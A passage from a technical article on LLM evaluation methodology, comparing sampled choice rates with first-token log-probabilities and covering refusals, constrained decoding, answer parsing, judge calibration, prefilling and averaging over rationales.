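for the chance that a behaviour appears at least once when each of $n$ different prompts gets one reply. With 10,000 prompts and a probability of 0.001 for each, the behaviour is almost certain to appear. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, likewise warn that events nobody saw during development can become prominent in use.

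Many rare behaviours, such as writing a harmful paragraph, have no single token whose probability an evaluator could read. Researchers have adapted rare-event methods from other fields to measure these behaviours. In importance sampling, for example, they make the rare outcome more likely and then weight each sample to correct for the change. These methods don't help if top-p or top-k has removed a token the behaviour requires, because the behaviour then can't appear no matter how many samples the evaluator draws.

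### Refusals and replies that fit no option

Suppose 100 draws of a less tidy version of the short-story item give 60 As, 20 Bs, 15 refusals to choose and 5 replies that the code can't parse. The rate for candour depends on how the evaluator handles the refusals and the unparseable replies.

| Treatment of the 20 replies | Calculation | Rate for candour |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 60/80 | 0.75 |
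| Count them as separate outcomes | 60/100 | 0.60 |
| Split them evenly between A and B | 70/100 | 0.70 |

The rate of As would be 0.60 if more pressure to choose had made all 20 Bs, and 0.80 if it had made them all As. Publishing the four counts lets readers calculate any of these figures.

Dropping the 20 replies corresponds to renormalising, since both keep only the cases where the model gives an answer. The two methods can still give different results. A reply that begins "I would tell her" may count as an A in the samples, but the log-probability method excludes it because its first token is neither letter.

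Splitting assumes that a model that won't choose is indifferent. Chawla and colleagues built a related assumption into their statistical model, because language models often decline to choose in hard ethical cases and may announce that they are picking at random. With probability $\alpha$ the choice is a fair coin flip, and otherwise it follows the ranking:

$$p = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{ranking}}$$

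If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the ranking alone would give 0.75, the result is 0.70. They estimated $\alpha$ from the parsed choices, after discarding outputs that named neither option. The coin flips in their model are therefore random picks that look like ordinary answers, so counting refusals would not detect them.

Refusals also tend to cluster on particular items. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a study of 20 moral dilemmas, flagged 4.30% of its main trials as refusals, and most of these came from two dilemmas about veterinary care. An item can therefore have hardly any usable answers even when the overall refusal rate is low. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was an exception to the pattern. In 118 of its 121 flagged replies, it discussed the dilemma but declined to put a moral question on a numeric scale. Counting these replies together with blocked requests would make the model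 look more evasive than it was.

### When the software allows only the answers

An evaluator can prevent refusals with constrained decoding. Before each draw, the software sets the probability of every token that would break a required format to zero and rescales the rest. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that this generally improves performance on tasks with correct answers, partly because probability moves from invalid outputs to valid ones. When the task is to measure a choice, this shift can change what the result means.

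In the realistic version of the item, A had a probability of 0.30, B had 0.10 and other tokens had 0.60. If a mask allows only A and B at the first position, the decoder draws A with probability 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, which is the renormalised probability by definition. A thousand constrained samples will therefore match the log-probability result for any item and model, apart from sampling error. A match can confirm that both pieces of code used the same prompt and tokens, but it gives no evidence about the 60% of replies that would have started differently, because masking and renormalising both exclude them.

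When answers are longer than one token, a mask can reverse a preference. Suppose the only permitted replies are "Tell her" and "Praise", and the model starts with "Tell" with probability 0.40 and "Praise" with probability 0.20. After "Tell", the next word is "her" a quarter of the time, while "Praise" always ends the reply. Without the mask, the model writes "Tell her" with probability 0.10 and "Praise" with probability 0.20, so "Tell her" makes up one third of the valid replies. With the mask, the model starts with "Tell" with probability 0.40/0.60 and must then write "her", so "Tell her" makes up two thirds.

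*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains the general reason. A mask checks whether a token can lead to a valid answer, but an exact calculation would also weight the token by the probability that the model then completes one.

Commercial "structured output" features often require JSON, a data format that begins with a brace. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) extends the idea of answer mass to the whole output by tracking the share of probability on permitted tokens at each step. In its toy example, that share stays below 0.53 and is close to zero for the early tokens, because the unconstrained model would have begun with something like "The answer is". The model therefore gives its answer after an opening it would hardly ever have written. A fair comparison between these samples and log-probabilities has to use the probabilities that follow the same JSON opening.

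Two forced-choice methods can also behave very differently depending on how they restrict the answer. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, had ten open models play survey respondents and collected their answers in eight ways, for a total of 32 million simulated responses. They checked whether the answers stayed the same when they reversed the options or replaced the options' full text with letters. For the largest models, agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.53 when only answer tokens were allowed, 0.74 when the answer sat inside JSON, and 0.76 when the model answered freely and then classified its own reply. These figures measure stability in a role-playing task, so they don't settle which method best captures a model's own choices.

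### Sorting replies into options

Without a mask, the evaluator's code has to work out which option the model chose in each reply. The simplest method is a string rule, such as taking the first capital A or B in the reply. That rule would count "Although A is more honest, I choose B" as an A.

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested string rules on 36 models, asking each to finish with "Final answer:" and its answer. On multiple-choice questions, the rules lowered Qwen-3 32B's measured accuracy by 23.8 percentage points. Only 0.5 points came from replies that the code couldn't parse, and the other 23.3 came from answers that it extracted but failed to match correctly. The scores of the four Gemma-3 models changed by at most 0.3 points. A low rate of parsing failures is therefore poor evidence that the classification is right, and matching errors can look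 like differences between models.

Another language model, usually called a judge, can read each reply instead, but it has to be capable enough. As a judge in the same study, Qwen-3 0.6B was right on only 50% of the answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, compared with 88% for the string rules and 99% for Qwen-3 14B.

Even a fairly accurate judge can shift a choice rate. Let $q_A$ be the probability that the judge recognises a true A and $q_B$ the probability that it recognises a true B. If the true rate is $p$, the judge will report

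$$p_{\text{obs}} = p\,q_A + (1-p)(1-q_B)$$

With $p = 0.75$, $q_A = 0.90$ and $q_B = 0.98$, the reported rate is 0.68. More samples will only make the evaluator more certain of 0.68. Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} + q_B - 1}{q_A + q_B - 1}$$

Here this is 0.66/0.88, which recovers 0.75. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the two recognition rates from replies that people have also labelled, and includes the uncertainty from that labelled set in the confidence interval. The rates may differ for a model with another writing style. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to report the judge's accuracy for each model, and not to use one calibration for several models when that accuracy differs greatly between them.

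Some evaluators combine string matching with a judge. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) applies six string patterns, sends only the unmatched replies to a judge and records which method scored each row, so readers can separate replies matched by a pattern from those scored by the judge. But the judge can't catch replies that a pattern matched wrongly, because it never sees them. An audit therefore also has to sample from the matched replies.

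Checking a judge's output format isn't enough either, because a correctly formatted verdict can still be wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited 486,620 judge calls and found that essentially all the multiple-choice verdicts were in the required format. It also used human validation and deliberately difficult cases to check whether the verdicts were right. In one of these cases, a model mentioned the correct answer, contradicted itself and never settled on one, and the judge correctly recorded no answer.

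The most useful check for a forced-choice study is to have people label a random sample of each model's replies without seeing the code's verdicts. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had 11 people make 3,212 such judgements and found 97.5% agreement with the judge that supplied their reference labels. A smaller sample gives weaker assurance. If people find no errors in the code's verdicts on 100 replies, the error rate could still be about 3%.

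Evaluators should also keep the raw replies. For *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5 to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday scenarios, querying it five times for each combination of society and scenario. They later found that a parsing error had left the stored ratings incomplete, but they could correct the data because they had saved the raw replies.

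### Three hundred calls and two airports

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found a case where sampling seemed to miss most of a model's preferences. They asked Llama-3.3-70B 300 times to name one destination for a traveller flying out of Indianapolis. At a temperature of 0.2, every reply was Chicago O'Hare. At a temperature of 1, 97% of the replies were O'Hare and 3% were Chicago Midway. They then asked the model to give a probability for each destination on a list of 300 airports, and a single reply typically covered about 30. About 20 of these replies at each temperature covered 34 or 35 different destinations in total.

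Huang and colleagues concluded that single-choice sampling fails to capture the structure of the distribution. For the question "which destination would the model name?", however, the 300 calls are direct evidence. If the other airports had together held even 5% of the probability, the chance of missing all of them in 300 draws would have been about one in five million. The two temperatures also fit together. Odds of 97 to 3, raised to the fifth power for a temperature of 0.2, become about 35 million to one, so 300 identical replies are what the arithmetic predicts if a single token decides between the airports. (A default top-p or top-k setting could still have cut off some unlikely destinations.)

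The written probabilities are text that the model generates in response to a different prompt, so they can differ from how often it makes each choice. A model can write "O'Hare: 15%" while naming O'Hare 97% of the time when asked for one airport. The written probabilities may well be more useful for simulating a population of travellers. Ahnert and colleagues found that written probabilities gave the closest match to the distribution of answers in groups of real survey respondents. Huang and colleagues did not compare either result with real travel choices, so their study doesn't show which is more realistic.

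The comparison also doesn't test whether sampling agrees with log-probabilities. Huang and colleagues judged using log-probabilities infeasible, because scoring 300 airport codes of several tokens each would take 300 to 900 passes per distribution and most providers return log-probabilities for only the top few tokens. Checking only the two airports that appeared would have taken far fewer passes. With the same single-choice prompt, a temperature of 1 and no truncation, the probability of the full reply naming O'Hare should be close to 0.97.

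## Text that comes before the answer

A model asked for an airport may start with "I would suggest", and a model answering a forced-choice item may also write something before its choice. This is the main reason why sampled rates and first-token log-probabilities differ. The choice rate is a sum over everything the model may write first:

$$P(A) = \sum_t P(t)\,P(A \mid t)$$

Here $t$ is a possible opening text, $P(t)$ is the probability that the reply begins with it, and $P(A \mid t)$ is the probability that the answer A comes immediately afterwards. The answer appears in only one place in a reply, so the terms describe separate cases and their probabilities add. The text $t$ may be a preamble such as "Sure! My answer is", a rationale, a refusal, or empty. Every reply begins with the empty text, so its $P(t)$ is 1 and its term is the probability that the first token is A. A refusal's term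 is 0 because no answer follows it.

A first-token reading includes only the term for the empty text. In the realistic version of the item about the short story, that leaves out 60% of replies. Suppose an evaluator lets those replies run to the end and sorts them by how they began:

| First token | Probability | Ends in A | Ends in B | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
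| "I" | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| "Both" | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| "Option" | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Asterisks | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Others | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Of the missing 0.60, responses that go on to choose A account for 0.15, those that choose B for 0.35, and refusals for 0.10. Sampling therefore gives A and B equally often, but the renormalised first-token probability of A is 0.75. Neither piece of code has a bug, and taking more samples won't make the two results agree.

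The size of the gap depends on how often the model answers late and on how different its late answers are. Let $M$ be the answer mass at the first token, $D$ the probability that the model answers later in the reply, and $q$ the share of those later answers that are A. If the evaluator drops refusals from the sampled rate, then

$$\hat{p}_A - p_{\text{sampled}} = \frac{D}{M + D}\,(\hat{p}_A - q)$$

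For this item $M$ is 0.40, $D$ is 0.50 and $q$ is 0.15/0.50 = 0.30, so the gap is 0.556 × 0.45 = 0.25. A model that opens nearly every reply with "Sure!" has a tiny answer mass, but the two numbers will still match if its late answers also split three to one. There is no general reason to expect them to split that way. A reply that begins "Both have their merits" is already diplomatic, and may well be more likely to end in the diplomatic option. A high answer mass limits the gap. If $M$ is 0.95, the gap can't exceed 0.05, whatever the late answers are.

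### How often the first token and the reply disagree

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) provided the first systematic evidence that this matters in practice, in *My Answer is C*. They tested six instruction-tuned models (three sizes of Llama 2 and three models from Mistral) on MMLU and on 414 questions about public issues from Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, they recorded the answer letter with the highest first-token probability. They also had the model write a full reply with greedy decoding, and used a classifier to identify which option the reply gave. The classifier was trained on hand-labelled replies and was right 99% of the time, compared with 55% for a string-matching rule. They counted a mismatch whenever the letter and the reply gave different options.

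On the opinion questions, the mismatch rate for Llama 2 fell from 66.2% for the smallest version to 13.3% for the largest. The results on MMLU were similar:

| Model | Mismatch on MMLU | Accuracy of replies | Accuracy of first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
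| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Refusals explain some of these mismatches. The smallest Llama 2 refused about half of the opinion questions, and on MMLU it refused every question in a category called "moral scenarios". The answer letters still had first-token probabilities, so the first-token method recorded a moral judgement where a user would have received none. Wang and colleagues also found a considerable share of mismatches in replies that did choose an option.

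A stricter instruction to start with a single letter lowered the mismatch rate for five of the six models, but didn't eliminate mismatches. Showing the models an example of the format raised the rate for most of them. The example ended with "Answer: C", and the first-token method then gave C as the answer about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2, up from 32% with the strict instruction. The full replies were spread more evenly over the options.

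Because the replies came from greedy decoding, these mismatch rates don't measure differences between choice rates. If the most probable first token is an answer letter, the greedy reply starts with that letter and will nearly always count as a match. The item about the short story would count as a match because A is the most probable first token, even though the two estimates of its choice rate differ by 0.25. The mismatch rate can therefore be low even when the two estimates differ by a large amount, which matters for measuring preferences.

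*Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) compared three ways of taking an answer from ten models, including base models: the most probable letter, the most probable option text, and a freely written reply. On MMLU, the letter matched the reply on 25% to 85% of questions, depending on the model. Agreement was higher on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, at 56% to 93%. The option text usually matched the reply less often than the letter did.

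On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the model Vicuna-7B scored 22% with free replies and 20% with letters, but the two methods chose the same option only half of the time. An evaluator who compared only the average scores would miss this disagreement. Some of it may come from the wording of the study's prompts, because the letter method ended the prompt with "The correct answer is", while the free replies answered the question itself.

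Wang, Hu and colleagues followed up in April 2024 with *Look at the Text*, which tested whether first-token answers or written replies are steadier when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. They used MMLU and four models, adding Google's Gemma 7B, which had the highest mismatch rate at 56.8%. They introduced typos, swapped words, shuffled the options and added options such as "I do not know". For the three models with high mismatch rates, the written replies were steadier under every change. With three extra options, for example, the first-token answer changed on nearly 70% of questions in the worst case. For Mistral 7B, which had a mismatch rate of only 10.2%, the two kinds of answer were about equally steady.

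Some of the instability came from reading the wrong position. Llama 2 always started its reply with a space token, and Gemma usually started by repeating "Answer:". In the sum above, each of these is a short $t$ that the first-token reading leaves out. When Wang and colleagues read the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma, the answers became slightly steadier, but the written replies were still steadier. A steadier measurement isn't necessarily a better one. The smallest Llama 2 refused all 895 questions in "moral scenarios", so its written replies showed no bias towards any letter.

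### What newer models put first

Those models are all old now, and many newer ones follow the format. Wasson and colleagues found almost no probability outside the two labels for most of their models. But the answer mass still varies enormously between models and prompts, and it is hard to predict without measuring it.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) reports how often the most probable first token was a valid answer letter. On MMLU, this happened 86% of the time for Qwen-2-7B, but 9.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.7% for Phi-4. A valid letter can still be an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C", so the paper also reports how many different second tokens followed it.

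Further training can concentrate almost all of the probability on one opening word that has nothing to do with the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that *Gemma4-31B-it*, an instruction-tuned Google model, gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers forced the model to start with one of the 19 next most likely tokens instead, it solved about as many problems. The first-token distribution of a model like this shows how it usually opens a reply, and the answer depends on what it writes later.

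The spread is just as wide when the answer is a number. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) first measured how likely a model was to reply with only a valid number, then scored every number it could pick from a given range. For a range of 30, the probability of a valid reply ran from 0.211 to almost 1 in the instruction-tuned cases that the researchers kept for their main analysis. Among those they excluded, it fell to 0.002, and lower in one case.

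The most extreme case comes from *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked the model to forecast how many out of 100 readers, who had seen only a short note about the passage, would get the question right. The allowed forecasts were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Three Qwen3 models nearly always answered the quoted question before giving the forecast. One reply was the letter A, a line break and the number 50.

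The forecast was therefore in the reply, but one line below the position that the scoring code read. At the first token, the five permitted numbers together had a median probability of about 3 in a million billion for the smallest Qwen3 model. Renormalising these tiny probabilities still produced a neat distribution over the five forecasts. Guo and colleagues used the AUC to check the forecasts against whether a reader got the question right. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and the average for the three models was 0.493. When the researchers deleted the quoted instruction to answer with a letter, the models stopped putting a letter first.

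A renormalised probability can be useful even when the answer mass is tiny. In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues looked at a widely used program that asks a model whether its own earlier answer was true. On a set of trivia questions, the tokens "True" and "False" had a median combined probability of at most 5 in 100 million. The renormalised probability of "True" still separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUC of 0.860. But it didn't measure how often the model would say "True", because the model would hardly ever have begun its reply with either word.

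### Starting the reply for the model

If a model tends to write a preamble, an evaluator can put a fixed opening such as "My answer is:" at the start of the model's turn and read the next-token distribution after it. This technique is called prefilling. With the opening that Cappelletti and colleagues chose, the share of MMLU questions on which a valid letter was the most probable next token rose from 9.5% to 99.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy also rose, by an average of 6 percentage points for that model and 26 for Gemma-2-9B. Adding an instruction to the prompt gave smaller and less reliable gains.

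Prefilling the start of the answer doesn't work for every model. Phi-4 reached only 41% valid letters on MMLU even with prefilling. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, prefilled Mistral-7B-Instruct had a probability below 1 in 10,000 of giving a bare valid number, for every range tested. How the prefilled text ends also matters. Guo and colleagues found two models whose chat templates left out a final space, so a space or a line break was the most likely next token. With another model, all five forecasts began with the same token, so they were impossible to tell apart however high their total probability was.

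Even when prefilling works, it changes which quantity the evaluator measures. The choice rate is a sum over all the texts the model might write first, and prefilling gives one of them a weight of 1 and drops the rest. Suppose that in the item about the short story, the model gives A a probability of 0.54 and B 0.45 after "My answer is:". The answer mass is now 0.99 and the renormalised probability of A is about 0.55. That is a valid choice rate for a reply that begins with those words, but sampling without the opening gives 0.50. The evaluator can't detect this difference from the high answer mass, which only measures how likely a letter is to come next.

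The forecasting experiment shows the same thing with real data. Guo and colleagues prefilled the words "Out of 100 such readers, about", which raised the average AUC of the three Qwen3 models from 0.493 to 0.615. Across four models, reading the forecast from text the models wrote on their own gave an AUC about 0.08 lower than prefilling. The largest of the three Qwen3 models had written 70 for 232 of the 240 passages. Greedy decoding is partly responsible, because it hides how close the other options came. The prefilled forecasts were more useful for ranking, but their squared error was still slightly worse than that of a constant 50% forecast.

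For a study of choices, the natural check is to compare the prefilled reading with a sample of complete replies to the same prompt. Cappelletti and colleagues made a similar comparison on three tests and found that prefilled answers were often as accurate as free replies. But they compared accuracies, and the Vicuna result shows that two sets of answers can be equally accurate and still differ greatly. In the simulated surveys by Ahnert and colleagues, prefilling "My answer is" raised the largest models' agreement across presentations of the options only from 0.27 to 0.32.

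### Averaging over rationales

A reasoning model's choice rate is the average of the choice rates that follow each possible rationale, weighted by the probability of each rationale. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) defines a reasoning model's answer probability this way, and uses a separate symbol for the probability of the answer when the model doesn't think first, since the two can differ. An evaluator who turns reasoning off to get log-probabilities is measuring the probability without thinking, so the reasoning setting is one of the conditions under which the result holds.

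Nobody can add up the terms for every possible rationale, because there are far too many. The evaluator can sample some, however, and there are two ways to use them. One is to let the model finish each reply and count the letters, as in ordinary sampling. The other is a hybrid of the two routes: sample $K$ rationales, read the probability of A after each one, and average:

$$\hat{P}(A) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(A \mid t_k)$$

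Both methods give the right choice rate on average. The hybrid removes one source of randomness, the final draw between A and B, because it uses the probability in place of the outcome. How much this helps depends on how undecided the model still is when the rationale ends. The variance of a single counted answer, $p(1-p)$, splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \text{Var}\big[P(A \mid t)\big] + E\big[P(A \mid t)\,(1 - P(A \mid t))\big]$$

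The first part comes from differences between rationales, and the second from sampling the letter once the rationale is fixed. The hybrid estimator removes only the second part.

In one imaginary model, 70% of rationales give A a probability of 0.98, and the other 30% give it 0.02. In a second imaginary model, half of the rationales give A a probability of 0.6, and half give it 0.8.

| | Rationale settles the answer | Rationale leaves it open |
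|---|---|---|
| Choice rate for A | 0.692 | 0.700 |
| Variance of one counted answer | 0.213 | 0.210 |
| Variance of one hybrid reading | 0.194 | 0.010 |
| Standard error, 100 counted answers | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Standard error, 100 hybrid readings | 0.044 | 0.010 |

For the first model, the hybrid needs about nine fewer rationales per hundred than counting does. For the second, one hybrid reading is as informative as 21 counted answers. An evaluator can tell which case applies from the first few dozen values of $P(A \mid t)$. If nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1, counting is almost as good as the hybrid, and it works with models that don't return log-probabilities.

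Statisticians call this trick Rao-Blackwellization. Replacing a random result with its expected value, given part of the information, never increases the variance. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) applies this rule to estimates of KL divergence. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use it to train reasoning models. The usual training method samples a rationale and an answer, then gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Zhou, Liu and colleagues sample only the rationale and use the probability of the correct answer, given that rationale, as the reward. They prove that when only one answer string counts as correct, the training signal is the same on average and its variance is no higher. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) also estimates answer probabilities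 from several sampled rationales. It notes that an answer can be likely because many different rationales support it, even if no single complete reply has a high probability.

An easy mistake is to generate one rationale and read the probability after it. With the first imaginary model, this gives 0.98 or 0.02, and either would look like a very strong preference. Drawing the letter a hundred times after the same rationale doesn't help, because all the draws share that rationale. The rationales also have to come from the same decoding settings as the samples the evaluator wants to match, since temperature and truncation change how often each rationale appears.

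Another mistake is to average log-probabilities instead of probabilities. For the first model, the average log-probability of A is 0.7 × ln 0.98 + 0.3 × ln 0.02 = −1.19. Its exponential is 0.30, while the true rate is 0.692. The 30% of rationales that lead to B lower the average so much that the estimate falls below one half, which reverses the apparent preference. Zhou and colleagues make the related point that earlier training methods that used the log-probability as the reward optimise something slightly different from how often the model is right.

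The order of averaging and renormalising also matters. Suppose one rationale is followed by A with probability 0.90 and B with 0.10, and another, equally likely, by A with 0.02 and B with 0.18, because the model then usually declines to choose. Averaging first gives 0.46 for A and 0.14 for B, which renormalises to 0.77 for A. Renormalising first gives A 0.90 after one rationale and 0.10 after the other, which averages to 0.50. Only averaging first matches what an evaluator would get by counting answers and dropping refusals. Renormalising first gives both rationales equal weight, even though the second rarely leads to an answer.

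Finally, the code has to join the rationale and the answer the way the model would. Zhou and colleagues found that a tokenizer may handle the closing bracket of an answer tag differently depending on the text that follows it. They avoided the problem by cutting each rationale just before that bracket. A mismatch at the join would put the model in a context it rarely reaches in its own writing, and that alone could make the measured probabilities inaccurate.

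### When a rationale changes the ranking

The hybrid estimator measures the choice rate with reasoning, but an evaluator may also want to know how much that rate differs from the rate without reasoning. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, using models that predict what shoppers will do. Retailers use such models to decide, for instance, who should receive a coupon. The model reads a customer's history and an offer, predicts whether the customer will act, and can explain its prediction in the customer's voice.

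They took the prediction in three ways, keeping the facts in the prompt the same:

- In the scored readout, the prompt asked for only YES or NO, and the score was the renormalised probability of YES at the first token.
- In the generated readout, the model first wrote a rationale of two to four sentences. The software then added the same request for YES or NO and read the probability in the same way.
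- In the verbal readout, the model wrote its estimate as a number from 0 to 100 before giving any verdict.

The generated readout is therefore a log-probability taken after one rationale, which makes it a hybrid estimate with $K = 1$ rather than an example of the sampling route. The study never counts sampled answers, so it shows how a rationale affects a log-probability reading but not whether either reading would match a count.

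Five of the models were versions of Qwen3.5-27B with different training, and the sixth was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The four tasks were to predict which customers would redeem a grocery coupon in Southeast Asia, redeem an online shopping voucher, respond to a US grocery campaign, or leave when a shop stopped selling a product. The researchers compared the predictions with what the customers did. The scored readout ranked customers better in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. The table shows its lead in AUC points, each worth 0.01, for the Qwen versions on three of the tasks.

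| Further training | Coupon | Voucher | US campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.2 | +2.5 | +3.9 |
| Many kinds of decision, answer first | +1.5 | +8.4 | |
| Simulated personas, answer first | +9.5 | +14.5 | |
| The target task itself, answer first | | | +3.0 |
| Many kinds of decision, with rationales | +13.7 | +12.5 | +9.3 |

On average, the lead was 1.4 points without further training, 7.4 after training to give the answer first, and 11.8 after training with rationales. Kraisingkorn and colleagues suggest that rationales did more harm after training with rationales because this training teaches the model to reach a confident verdict in a fixed pattern, which transfers badly to a slightly different prompt. The trend in the table is rough, however, since the largest gap, 14.5 points, and one of the smallest both come from models trained to answer first.

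One of the other two combinations used GPT-5.5, which returns no log-probabilities and so has no scored readout. The researchers instead compared numbers written before and after the explanation, and those written before it were better by 1.4 points. In the other combination, on the task about discontinued products, the model's generated readout put all 380 customers in the same category. Its scored readout reached an AUC of 0.766, so the model had information that helped separate the customers, but the rationale kept it out of the generated readout.

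The researchers report that a result of 12 out of 13 would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. That calculation assumes the 13 combinations are independent, which they aren't, because the same few models appear in several tasks and all but GPT-5.5 come from one base model. Leaving out the two unusual combinations gives 10 out of 11, which has a probability of about 0.012 on the same assumption. The consistent direction is still good evidence for this family of models, but much weaker evidence for others. The smaller gaps also call for caution, because the researchers found that changing only the serving software moved AUCs by 0.5 to 2.4 points, although the order of the results stayed the same.

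A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that the rationale is the cause. On the voucher task, Kraisingkorn and colleagues changed only whether the decision came before or after the reasoning. The AUC was 0.736 with the decision first and 0.649 with the reasoning first. Inserting an empty or neutral block of reasoning barely changed the AUC, which was 0.745 and 0.744 respectively, compared with 0.748 without a block. The drop therefore came from the content of the rationale, not the reasoning format. An explanation written after the decision can't lower the AUC in this way because it comes too late to change $P(A \mid t)$.

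Some of the gap may be sampling noise. A single rationale gives a noisy estimate of the average over all rationales, and noise makes any ranking worse. Combining three sampled rationales recovered 28% of the gap. The researchers took this as evidence that noise isn't the main cause, which seems right, though combining more rationales would probably recover somewhat more. The study doesn't show how the scored readout would compare with a full average over rationales.

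To see what went wrong, the researchers examined about 9,000 rationales. Each task had one especially strong predictor of the outcome, such as how often the customer had redeemed coupons before. On the coupon task, the predictions of the model trained with rationales had a rank correlation of 0.72 with this predictor in the scored readout, but only 0.31 after a rationale. Only 17% of the rationales mentioned the predictor. They tended to give a plausible reason, often about prices, regardless of the customer. On the US campaign task, a third of that model's rationales began with one of the same three phrases. The predictions of the model trained on the target task stayed closely tied to the strongest predictor, with correlations of 0.74 in the scored readout and 0.72 after a rationale, and its gap was small.

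The most visible effect of the rationales was extreme confidence, but how extreme it was did not track the size of the gap. On the coupon task, 87% of the probabilities that the rationale-trained model gave after a rationale were below 0.02 or above 0.98. On the US campaign task, the model without further training gave the most extreme probabilities of the three, yet its gap was only 3.9 points. These observations across a handful of models can't establish what causes the gap, but they do show that the first imaginary model above is realistic. When the probabilities after a rationale are this close to 0 or 1, reading them adds little to counting the answers.

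The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it also can't show whether two readouts give similar choice rates. On the coupon task, the model trained on many kinds of decision had almost the same AUC with the scored and generated readouts, 0.697 and 0.682. But the average probability of YES was 0.76 in the scored readout and 0.21 in the generated one, while 20% of the customers actually used the coupon. The two readouts therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model usually says YES, and comparing how well they rank customers doesn't settle which conclusion is right.

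The verbal readout came close to the best of both on this task, with an AUC of 0.689 and an average of 0.22. It did less well elsewhere. The model trained on the target task lost 4.6 AUC points when it had to write a number, and the tuned models gave nearly the same number every time when asked for a kind of rate that wasn't in their training.

All of these tasks involve predicting shoppers, and rationales may have different effects in other settings. Ahnert and colleagues tested rationales in their simulated surveys. Here the models did generate their answers, writing them in JSON either directly or after a field for reasoning. Both formats matched real respondents better than first-token probabilities did on three surveys about voting. The direct format was slightly better on each, with gains of 0.15, 0.24 and 0.22 in F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.14, 0.22 and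 0.20 with reasoning. On a fourth survey, about social change, the gain was larger with reasoning, at 0.05 against 0.02.

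## How to test whether the two routes agree

To find out why a sampled rate and a log-probability differ, an evaluator can start with a case in which the two must match, then change one condition at a time until they differ. The last condition changed is the cause of the difference.

### Changing one thing at a time

The first test compares the two routes on a single token. The evaluator applies the chat template once, saves the token sequence and uses it for both routes. The evaluator then samples one token per request at a temperature of 1, with no truncation or repetition penalties. The share of samples that are A should equal the probability of A, within binomial error. A larger difference means there is a bug or a setting isn't what the evaluator thinks it is.

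Software defaults can cause such a mismatch. According to its *v1 guide*, vLLM, a program for running open models, by default returns log-probabilities from the model's raw output, before it applies temperature or penalties. A script that samples at a temperature of 0.7 will therefore receive log-probabilities that don't match the distribution it samples from. Other interfaces may rescale the few probabilities they return to add up to 1. When an interface does this, *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a study of how to protect exercises against AI cheating, recommends counting sampled answers instead.

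Lowering the temperature to get repeatable answers would ruin the test, because at a temperature of 0 nearly every sampled rate is 0 or 1. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the items' rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at a temperature of 1, and lowering it to 0 triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4.

The log-probabilities can also vary for the same prompt, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found with GPT-4.1, so the evaluator should then take several readings and average the probabilities. To check whether the model behind the interface changed during sampling, the evaluator can take one set of readings before sampling and another afterwards. The test in *Log Probability Tracking* averages each token's log-probability within each set and measures the mean absolute distance between the two sets of averages. It then shuffles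 the readings between the sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. If few shuffles give a distance as large as the original one, something changed.

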